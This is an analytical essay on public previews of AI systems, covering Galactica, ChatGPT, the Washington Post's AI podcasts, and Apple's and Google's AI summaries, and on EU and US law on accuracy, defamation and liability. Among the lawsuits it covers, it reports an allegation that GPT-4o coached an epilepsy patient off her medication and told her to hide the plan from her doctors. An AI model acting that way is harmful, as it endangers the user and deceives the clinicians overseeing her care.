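On November 15, 2022, Meta opened a website where anyone could try Galactica, a language model for science. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) trained it on 106 billion tokens, mostly from 48 million papers and other scholarly texts. They argued that such models would replace search engines as the way people access scientific knowledge, and could write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that a user could type some text and get "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

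Taylor and colleagues were more cautious later in the research paper. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% and 19% for two general models of similar or larger size. The researchers called Galactica's performance low in absolute terms and wrote that it was critical to have a way to verify a model's output before using the model in a finished product.

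The website also displayed a warning with every output, according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*. The fine print read, "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier* quotes another warning, in capitals, that told users never to follow a language model's advice "WITHOUT VERIFICATION".

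Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested the demo on its first day. *Experiment with GALACTICA* (Davis, 2022) checks two Galactica articles claim by claim. When Davis requested an article on the experiment to determine the gravitational constant, Galactica instead described Gravity Probe B, a satellite that tested general relativity, and included a warning not to confuse the experiment with Gravity Probe B. The article also dated the physicist Leonard Schiff's doctorate to 1962, 25 years too late. The second article dated the first recorded transit of Venus across the sun to 362 BC, long before the telescope was invented. It also listed dozens of transits in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, although only two occur in a typical century.

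Other errors involved living people. When Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about a problem in computer vision, it credited a nonexistent paper and code repository to a real researcher at Meta. It did the same to a researcher at Google. Black predicted that both would "get citations for papers they didn't write", and that real papers would then repeat the citations. Studies of invented references in the scientific record have since confirmed his general prediction, though nobody has traced many of those references to Galactica.

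Tariq Desai, a data scientist quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Why Meta Took Down its ‘Hallucinating’ AI Model Galactica?*, asked Galactica for a literature review on whether HIV causes AIDS and got a false account with invented citations, but he found the system useful for exploring mathematics. Meta had also added filters that blocked some searches. Vice reported that searches for "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

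In Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor, Galactica's lead author, explains that the team raised the model's temperature to 0.7 for the demo. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable next token. The higher setting improved the prose but made the citations less accurate, so the Galactica paper's encouraging results on citations were a poor guide to what visitors to the website would see.

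Meta took the demo down on November 17. In a statement, it thanked people for their feedback and said the models were still available to researchers. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces the statement and questions why Meta paused the demo but left the models available. But the pause protected people who could use a website but couldn't run a large language model.

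### The argument over the withdrawal

When the demo closed, LeCun blamed the critics, writing, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also argued that the long-feared misuse of language models had largely not happened. He had a point about some of the examples, since anyone who asked for a history of bears in space knew the result would be fiction.

But the complaint about misuse doesn't apply to Davis or Desai, who asked for articles and reviews on scientific subjects, the use Meta had advertised. Users who make such requests aren't at fault when the answers are false.

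Black objected that a warning is not enough because a false scientific article looks like a true one. The Decoder's *Danger to science* quotes him as saying "we won't be able to stuff the text back in". The Conversation added that a system is no use for explaining if readers must already be experts to check its explanations. This argument is persuasive for Galactica's encyclopedia articles, but less so for tasks where checking is quicker than doing the work, such as finding a half-remembered paper, because the user can search for the title in seconds.

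In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and educator, praised the research and asked critics to be kinder to the researchers. But he would have preferred Meta to assess likely benefits and harms more thoroughly before releasing the demo, perhaps through limited-access trials. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly said in Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled* that Meta should have done "more serious user studies first".

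Ng's view fits the facts best, because these faults could have been found without a public release. A few dozen scientists, each asking about their own field, would have found the invented papers within an afternoon, and Meta could have fixed the temperature setting before anyone else saw the system.

Taylor later explained why the team went ahead, in an account that Willison (2023) reproduces. The eight people who built Galactica were overworked and, he wrote, "lost situational awareness at launch by releasing demo of a base model without checks". A base model has had little or no post-training. The team assumed that four disclaimers about hallucination would be enough, and wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask. Journalists asked about other things, so the team didn't get that data. In the interview with Lambert, Taylor describes the demo as a way for a small team to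 gather prompts quickly and catch up with larger rivals. He calls the criticism overblown, but says the team probably took much more risk than it should have.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that with Galactica "the gap between the expectation, and where the research was, was too big". Meta made researchers apply through a form for access to its next model, Llama, which LeCun said was because of the reaction to Galactica. Someone leaked Llama's weights about a week after its release.

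### ChatGPT, two weeks later

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) said the aim was to get feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. The first limitation it listed was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It said this was hard to fix, partly because training had no source of truth and partly because a more cautious model declined questions it could have answered correctly.

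OpenAI let users report bad answers inside the interface, ran a contest offering up to $500 in credits for useful reports, and promised regular updates. In an interview reported by the Deccan Herald, Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said the company was watching how people used the system and quickly changing it to address evident harms.

ChatGPT's audience was much larger than OpenAI had expected. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes. It had a million users within five days. Any estimate of harm based on the highest guess would have been at least ten times too low. A waiting list, like the one Google had just used for its AI Test Kitchen, would have kept the number of users from exceeding that guess.

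According to a column in Communications of the ACM, ChatGPT made "all the same kinds of mistakes that its predecessors did". Yet Galactica closed in two days, while ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing services ever. Several differences could explain this.

Meta promised more for Galactica than OpenAI did for its general chatbot, because it offered Galactica as a tool for writing science, which must be accurate. A chatbot user who wants a limerick or a draft email loses little if the system is bad at history, and a programmer can run the code it suggests to see whether it works.

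ChatGPT also differed in its training. OpenAI had trained it on human ratings and said this had substantially reduced untruthful outputs, though its announcement gave no error rate. In an example from the announcement, two models were asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. An earlier model wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506. OpenAI chose this example, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that ChatGPT was less likely to write a serious article on a false premise. ChatGPT was also less offensive. A VentureBeat reporter who had been disappointed by antisemitic text from Galactica was happy to find safeguards in ChatGPT.

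Ng thought that a lesser-known or more trusted company would have had more leeway than Meta, because many people blamed Meta for spreading disinformation on its social networks. Taylor agrees, and doubts that training on human ratings would have saved Galactica. Pineau goes further and says that Galactica hallucinated less than other models. The multiple-choice scores slightly support her claim, but they don't include ChatGPT.

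The two cases differ in too many ways for anyone to say how much each difference mattered. I would put most weight on the promise and the range of uses, since both affect how much a given error harms the user.

Meta's reputation probably determined how quickly the criticism became unbearable. Whether a preview stays online does not show how accurate it is. OpenAI kept ChatGPT available to the public and could keep learning from it, but users also kept receiving false answers.

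### The Washington Post's podcasts

Meta's team released Galactica without checks, while The Washington Post checked its AI product, "Your Personal Podcast," and released it despite bad results. The newspaper added the product to its mobile app in December 2025. Users choose topics, a length and AI hosts, and the system turns the paper's journalism into an audio briefing.

*‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) describes an internal review of the tests, in which staff marked each podcast script as publishable or not. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of scripts failed. The review concluded that further small changes to the model's instructions were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team still recommended release, and proposed to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom and label the podcasts as a work in progress that could contain errors.

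The failure rates overstate how often the scripts contained false statements. The Post had told testers to fail any script they were unsure about, because it wanted to find as many problems as possible, and a script could also fail for bias. Even if half the failures were doubtful scripts that an editor would have passed on a second look, between 34% and 42% of all scripts would still have been unfit to publish, and a daily listener would hear two or three of them a week.

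*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that staff found misattributed and invented quotations within 48 hours of the podcasts' launch. Some podcasts presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wrote that a serious newspaper would pull the tool immediately.

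The Post kept the podcast running. A spokesperson told TheWrap that digital products go through research, design, development and then a beta, and that a full launch follows only if the product succeeds with customers. Companies do test new buttons and page layouts this way, but the process works badly for quotations. Customers can enjoy a podcast without knowing that someone quoted in it never said the words, and they hear the errors before the Post decides whether the beta has succeeded.

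The Post was also unusually well placed to measure accuracy because the right answers were in its own articles, whereas most previews receive questions whose answers nobody has looked up. Software could have checked every quotation in a script against the articles and held back any script with a quotation that didn't match. This would have missed misleading commentary but caught many invented quotes before anyone heard them.

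### Apple's summaries and Google's AI Overviews

Users of Galactica or ChatGPT sought out an AI system, whereas Apple put AI-written summaries of news alerts on people's phone screens. In December 2024, one summary of several BBC alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name, and the BBC complained.

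Apple replied that the feature was in beta and promised an update to make clearer which text was a summary. In January 2025, after more errors and complaints, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. It later brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that summarising could change a headline's meaning. Suspending one category was a good response, since it removed the summaries that could do the most harm and kept those for group chats and deliveries. But Apple took about a month to do this after the BBC's first complaint.

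Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, were already past the preview stage when The Guardian investigated their health advice in January 2026. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists said was the opposite of what patients should do. Others gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that the ranges depend on factors such as age and sex, so someone with liver disease might wrongly think they were healthy. Google said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that much of the information was not inaccurate.

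Google then stopped showing overviews for some of the questions about liver tests, but The Guardian found that slightly different wording still produced them. Blocking individual questions is fast, but it covers only the ones a journalist happened to try. Google would have done better to withdraw overviews for every question about interpreting test results until it had checked a sample of the answers.

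Some withdrawals that look similar are responses to misuse rather than factual error. In July 2026, Google removed a Google Earth feature that generated artificial satellite images, one day after announcing the feature. People had shared images that appeared to break Google's policies, according to Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). Users had asked for invented images, so the feature had not made a factual error by producing them.

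### The parts of a workable preview

These cases suggest six things that a developer should settle before opening a preview. None of the three launches below had them all.

| Part | Galactica | ChatGPT | Washington Post podcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated question | Which questions scientists would ask, though the team explained this only later | A broad one, about strengths and weaknesses | Whether customers liked the product |
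| An error limit fixed in advance | None announced | None announced | None announced, despite three rounds of tests |
| Monitoring | The team wanted to study queries | OpenAI watched use and misuse | Newsroom staff flagged errors |
| A way to report errors | In practice, social media | A form in the interface, with prizes | An internal channel for staff |
| A rule for withdrawal | None announced; closed under criticism | None announced; stayed open | None announced; stayed open |
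| Notice to people already misinformed | None announced | None announced | None announced |

A public preview should address a question that only outside use can answer, such as what chemists ask a science model. The developer can test privately whether the model invents references. The question also determines whom to admit. If Taylor's team wanted chemists' questions, it could have invited only chemists, which would have kept journalists' questions out of its data.

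An error limit has to apply to something the developer can measure. For Galactica, the obvious choice was the share of references that exist. Its team had built an index of papers to train the model, so it could have checked every reference the demo produced against the index and hidden any that didn't match. Because the index had gaps, this would have hidden some real papers too, but a missing reference would have harmed users less than a false one. The Post could have required, for example, that 95% of scripts pass before launch. Only 32% passed in the best round of tests, so even a much lower threshold would have stopped the release.

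Monitoring shows whether the system stays within its error limit once the public starts using it. For example, a developer that tolerates errors in 5% of answers might check 200 randomly chosen answers each week and close the preview if 17 or more are wrong. If the true error rate rises to 10%, this rule has a 79% chance of closing the preview in the first week and a 96% chance within two weeks. If the rate is exactly 5%, the chance of a needless closure is about 2% in any one week and about 25% over a twelve-week preview. That seems acceptable when closing means a few days of extra checks. A developer that finds the risk too high can check more answers each week, or respond to the first bad week by drawing a second sample instead of closing the preview.

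A weekly sample will usually miss rare, serious errors, so the developer also needs people to report them. OpenAI collected reports best, by putting a form where users could see it and offering a reward for filling it in. But only ChatGPT users could fill in the form, and an answer may harm someone who has never used the system. The researchers named on papers that Galactica invented also needed a way to complain, as did the BBC.

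The rule for withdrawal should cover reported errors as well as those found in samples. It might require the developer to switch off a subject, as Apple eventually did with news, within a day of confirming one serious error, and to reopen it only after a fresh test. The developer should write the rule down beforehand, because the people who built the system will find reasons to keep it open. The Post's product team had seen the failure rates and still recommended release. A rule also protects the developer from closing a useful system merely because critics are loud, which LeCun thought had happened to Galactica. Someone outside the product team should have the authority to apply the rule. At the Post, that could have been the head of standards.

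Galactica also shows that the rule has to cover every form in which people can get the system. Meta released the demo website and the weights together, so when it closed the website within two days, it could not withdraw the weights. If Meta had opened the demo first and published the weights a month later, it could have fixed the citation settings in between and written the guide to responsible use that Pineau said the release lacked.

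The step developers most often leave out is telling the people who were already misinformed. A newspaper normally prints a correction where its readers will see it, but each listener to a personalised podcast may have heard a different script. The Post would have needed to record who received which script and send the correction to those people through the app. Apple's phones generate summaries on the device, so Apple probably couldn't tell who had seen the false summary about Mangione. A developer in that position can still publish the correction and show it to all users the next time they open the feature.

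## What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor the United States sets a maximum rate of factual error for a general chatbot. A developer's duties depend on what the system is for, whom its answers describe and what harm they cause. Labelling a system as research removes some duties under the EU's AI Act, but it barely weakens the laws protecting people from false statements about themselves.

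### Research under the AI Act

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

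A laboratory that builds a question-answering system to study retrieval, and lets only its own researchers use it, should be able to rely on these exclusions. It is less clear whether they apply once outsiders use the system. A public demo that also promotes the company has a second purpose, so Article 2(6) probably doesn't cover it. A free demo can still count as supplied to the market, because the Act's definition includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity.

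Recital 25, one of the passages explaining the Act's aims, adds two limits (AI Act Explorer). Other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when researchers use them, so a commercial chatbot doesn't become exempt because chemists use it to review papers. All research should also meet recognised ethical and professional standards.

*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, warns that the vague terms "sole purpose" and "real-world testing" could create loopholes, and that a strict reading could obstruct legitimate research. Until courts or regulators clarify the terms, a cautious developer should assume that the exclusions end when outsiders start using the system's answers for their own purposes.

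Losing the exclusion has modest consequences for most research chatbots, and none of the following duties requires their answers to be true. The developer must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text so that software can recognise it. The Slovenian regulator AKOS states in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule. A developer of a general-purpose model must also document it for companies that build on it, though the Act waives this for most models under open licences.

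Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. The developer must state the level in the instructions. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, and some products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Testing a high-risk system on people

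Article 60 lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions before release. The developer must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority and register the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the developer may proceed, unless national law requires express approval. A test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it. The developer must report serious incidents and remains liable for any damage.

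Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent before they take part. The developer must explain the purpose and length of the test, any inconvenience, and the right to refuse or leave without penalty. Participants who leave can have their personal data deleted. The consent must be dated and documented, and each participant must get a copy.

It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions, and participants must be told how to request this. A false belief can't be reversed the way an employer can reconsider a rejected application. For a system that answers questions, the nearest equivalent is to correct each participant promptly, as the doctors supervising Google's AMIE did at the end of each call. If that study had taken place in an EU clinic, it would have been hard to describe as laboratory testing because it involved patients,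 and medical device law might also have applied.

In 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* extended Article 60's testing rules, which had covered only the uses in Annex III, to products such as medical devices. The amending law took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the new testing provisions to August 2.

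The same law postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy, to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system lawfully on the market before its deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

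Until December 2027, a developer who tests an exam-marking system under Article 60 needs a plan, consent and oversight, while one who puts the same system straight on the market does not yet have to meet the Act's accuracy requirement. Other laws still apply to both, and a careful developer would test first anyway, but the Act gives a less careful one a reason to skip the test and release early.

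### False personal data

The AI Act leaves data protection law unchanged. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever controls the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking account of what the data are for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

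The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules against OpenAI. In April 2024, it complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but couldn't correct the date. A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. ChatGPT had invented a story in which he murdered two of his sons, and had mixed it with true details such as his home town and the number and sex of his children.

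OpenAI's difficulty is technical as well as legal. A language model computes a person's date of birth from billions of weights instead of reading it from an entry that someone can change, as a database does. A filter can stop the false answer from reaching users, but it may also block true information about the same person. noyb also objects that the false information stays in the model. Retrieval can help because it lets the system take the date from a page that someone can correct.

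Warning users is not enough either. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, supported telling users that answers may be made up, but concluded that this was not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. This makes sense because the principle protects the person the data describe, who may never see the warning.

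Research status provides only a limited exemption. Article 89 allows national laws to limit the right to correction where that right would seriously impair scientific research, provided that researchers have safeguards in place, but the accuracy principle still applies. A laboratory would also struggle to argue that correcting a false claim that a man killed his children would seriously impair its research.

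### Walters v. OpenAI

In the United States, people who object to false statements about themselves have mostly relied on defamation law. They generally have to show that the publisher communicated a false and damaging statement about them to a third person and was at fault. For a private person, fault usually means negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

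The first major ruling on a chatbot came from a Georgia court in May 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint he pasted in. When he then supplied a link, it replied that it couldn't open documents on the internet. After he tried again several times, it produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that this summary was false.

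The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three separate reasons. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice. He had also admitted that the answer did him no harm.

The court's reasoning on negligence matters most for a release decision. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all when it knew that the system made things up. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every false answer "no matter the care it took" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). That would be strict liability, or liability without fault. Knowing that a system makes errors is therefore not enough to show negligence, at least for this court. OpenAI's expert also testified that the company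 led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to settle much. He points out that if courts judge care by industry practice, OpenAI largely sets its own standard, while a smaller developer may struggle to match it. A university laboratory could have that problem, and its best evidence of care would probably be records of what it tested, what limits it set and what it did about the errors it found.

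An article from the American Enterprise Institute defends the ruling on the grounds that it encourages developers to behave well and discourages journalists from relying on chatbots. This division of responsibility is reasonable when the reader is a journalist who can check a court document, but it protects Walters much less if the reader is a neighbour or an employer.

### Wolf River, Starbuck and the Munich ruling

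Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger claim of harm. It sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview in Google's search results, which stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company says that customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim. If the courts don't treat it as a public figure, it will need to prove only negligence.

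Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. The *Complaint, Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025) alleges that Google's AI products spread "radioactive lies" for nearly two years. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case, but Judge Meghan Adams refused in July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

That decision doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and decide only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Google agreed to assume, for this motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

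The main difference from *Walters* is that Starbuck says he warned Google about the problem. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The 22 statements in the lawsuit all came later, between August 14 and October 17. They include invented accusations of rape and a criminal record he doesn't have. Adams had not seen the letters but reasoned that they might have identified the same falsehoods and that the people responsible for Google's AI might have read them and done nothing. If Starbuck can prove this, it would be evidence of actual malice.

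Some of his other evidence is much weaker. Starbuck says that Google's AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that it described a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a chatbot that, by his own account, constantly invents things. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) focuses on this unusual attempt to prove malice through the chatbot's own words. Adams would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. But chatbots don't normally have access to other users' conversations or to records of their makers' motives, so both "admissions" may be hallucinations too.

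Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck brought a similar case against Meta but later dropped it. That case therefore produced no ruling on these questions.

A Munich court went further and held Google legally liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). The court found that the Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). Google is contesting the decision. German courts can generally order a publisher to stop repeating a false statement without finding that it was careless, so a developer could lose in Munich even if a Georgia court would find it not at fault.

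*AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026) explains that in England and Wales, by contrast, claimants must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. That is difficult if only one person saw the answer and didn't believe it. Chatbots often word their answers differently for each user, which also makes it hard to show how many people received the accusation.

### What a disclaimer is worth

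Disclaimers helped OpenAI in *Walters* by supporting the finding that a reasonable reader wouldn't have believed the answer, and by serving as evidence that OpenAI had taken care. But the court also relied on facts about Riehl. He knew from experience that ChatGPT produced made-up information, he had the real complaint, and ChatGPT had just returned a message that it couldn't open the link.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants accepted the system's wrong answers even though they knew it was a prototype. A court that heard such evidence might doubt that a small-print disclaimer makes a reasonable person disbelieve a detailed accusation. Tedone expects arguments based on disclaimers to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more.

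Google cited its disclaimers in its defense against Starbuck, but Adams declined to consider them yet because nobody had shown what they said, how prominent they were or which users had seen them. A developer that hopes to rely on a warning should therefore record its wording, its position on the screen and when users saw it. Adams also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed the statement.

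Even a well-documented warning would do little to protect a developer from liability for a falsehood it already knows about. General knowledge that a model hallucinates did not amount to fault in *Walters*, but a letter identifying a particular false accusation might. The complaint form that a preview needs for practical reasons therefore matters legally too, but it could count against a developer that ignores the complaints.

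### Dangerous advice to users

Defamation law doesn't help someone who is harmed by following a false answer about medicine. Several such people or their families have sued OpenAI, and their allegations remain unproven. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports a wrongful death suit by the parents of Bowen Wan. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide the plan from her doctors. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blockage in the arteries of his lungs.

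Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). Among other things, they allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and that OpenAI presented it as safe when it was not. The second allegation is about the company's own promises, which it can control much more easily than the model's answers. If it succeeds, a "research preview" label will do little to protect a developer whose advertising tells people to rely on the system.

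In the EU, an injured user might bring a product liability claim, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. A new directive covers software that goes on the market after December 9, 2026. But its recitals distinguish products from information, and the EU's Court of Justice drew the same distinction in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper column. The column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A court could treat a chatbot's wrong answer as a fault in software or as bad information, and the outcome of a claim may depend on which it chooses.

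### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that these laws leave a gap because the plausible errors they call "careless speech" often harm nobody enough to justify a lawsuit. They reviewed EU law and found that duties to tell the truth are limited and apply mainly to particular sectors. They propose extending such duties to companies that provide language models, drawing on the standards that govern science, education, archives and libraries.

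In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case about Google's autocomplete, which had suggested the words "Scientology" and "fraud" after a businessman's name. The court held that Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance, but had to act once someone told it that a suggestion was unlawful. This rule is workable for false statements about named people. It helps less with subtle errors about history or science, which don't describe anyone who would complain.

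A general duty of truth would face a serious free-speech challenge in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that false statements as such fall outside constitutional protection. Whether a model's output is protected speech is unsettled. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that US courts should hold the companies responsible for the harm their chatbots cause. Even if the output is not protected, users have an interest in receiving information, and a government that can punish false answers has to decide which answers are false.

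The other objection is that no developer can guarantee the truth of every answer. A duty to do so would be the strict liability that the court rejected in *Walters*, and developers would probably respond by answering fewer questions. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that the Munich ruling will make AI search more cautious and stop it from naming businesses it can't clearly identify. Those businesses would lose customers even though no one had said anything false about them.

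Wachter and her colleagues want to require companies to reduce careless speech, not eliminate it, and want open, democratic processes to guide how models are brought closer to the truth. This answers much of the objection about feasibility, because a regulator could require a developer to measure its error rate, publish the result and correct falsehoods that people report, without ruling on each answer. Such a duty would still cost small laboratories more, relative to their budgets, than large companies. It would be easiest to justify for systems that give medical or legal advice, where errors do the most harm and experts can usually identify them.

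### Duties by form of release

The table assumes that the system can produce statements about real people. The AI Act column applies to releases in the EU.

| Form of release | AI Act | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only, for research | Usually none | Data protection law, including accuracy |
| Study with set tasks in a laboratory | Usually none | The same, plus ethics review and consent |
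| Study in real conditions | Articles 60 and 61, if the system is high-risk | The same, plus liability for harm and any medical device rules |
| Limited access for outsiders | Depends on whether research is the only purpose | Correcting false personal data; responding to complaints |
| Public preview | Notice that it is an AI; marking of generated text; accuracy if high-risk, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The same, plus defamation law and honest advertising |
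| Programming interface | The same, plus documentation for customers who build on a general-purpose model | The same, with responsibility partly shared with customers |
| Downloadable weights | Fewer duties for most models under open licences | The same in principle, but the developer can't correct copies |
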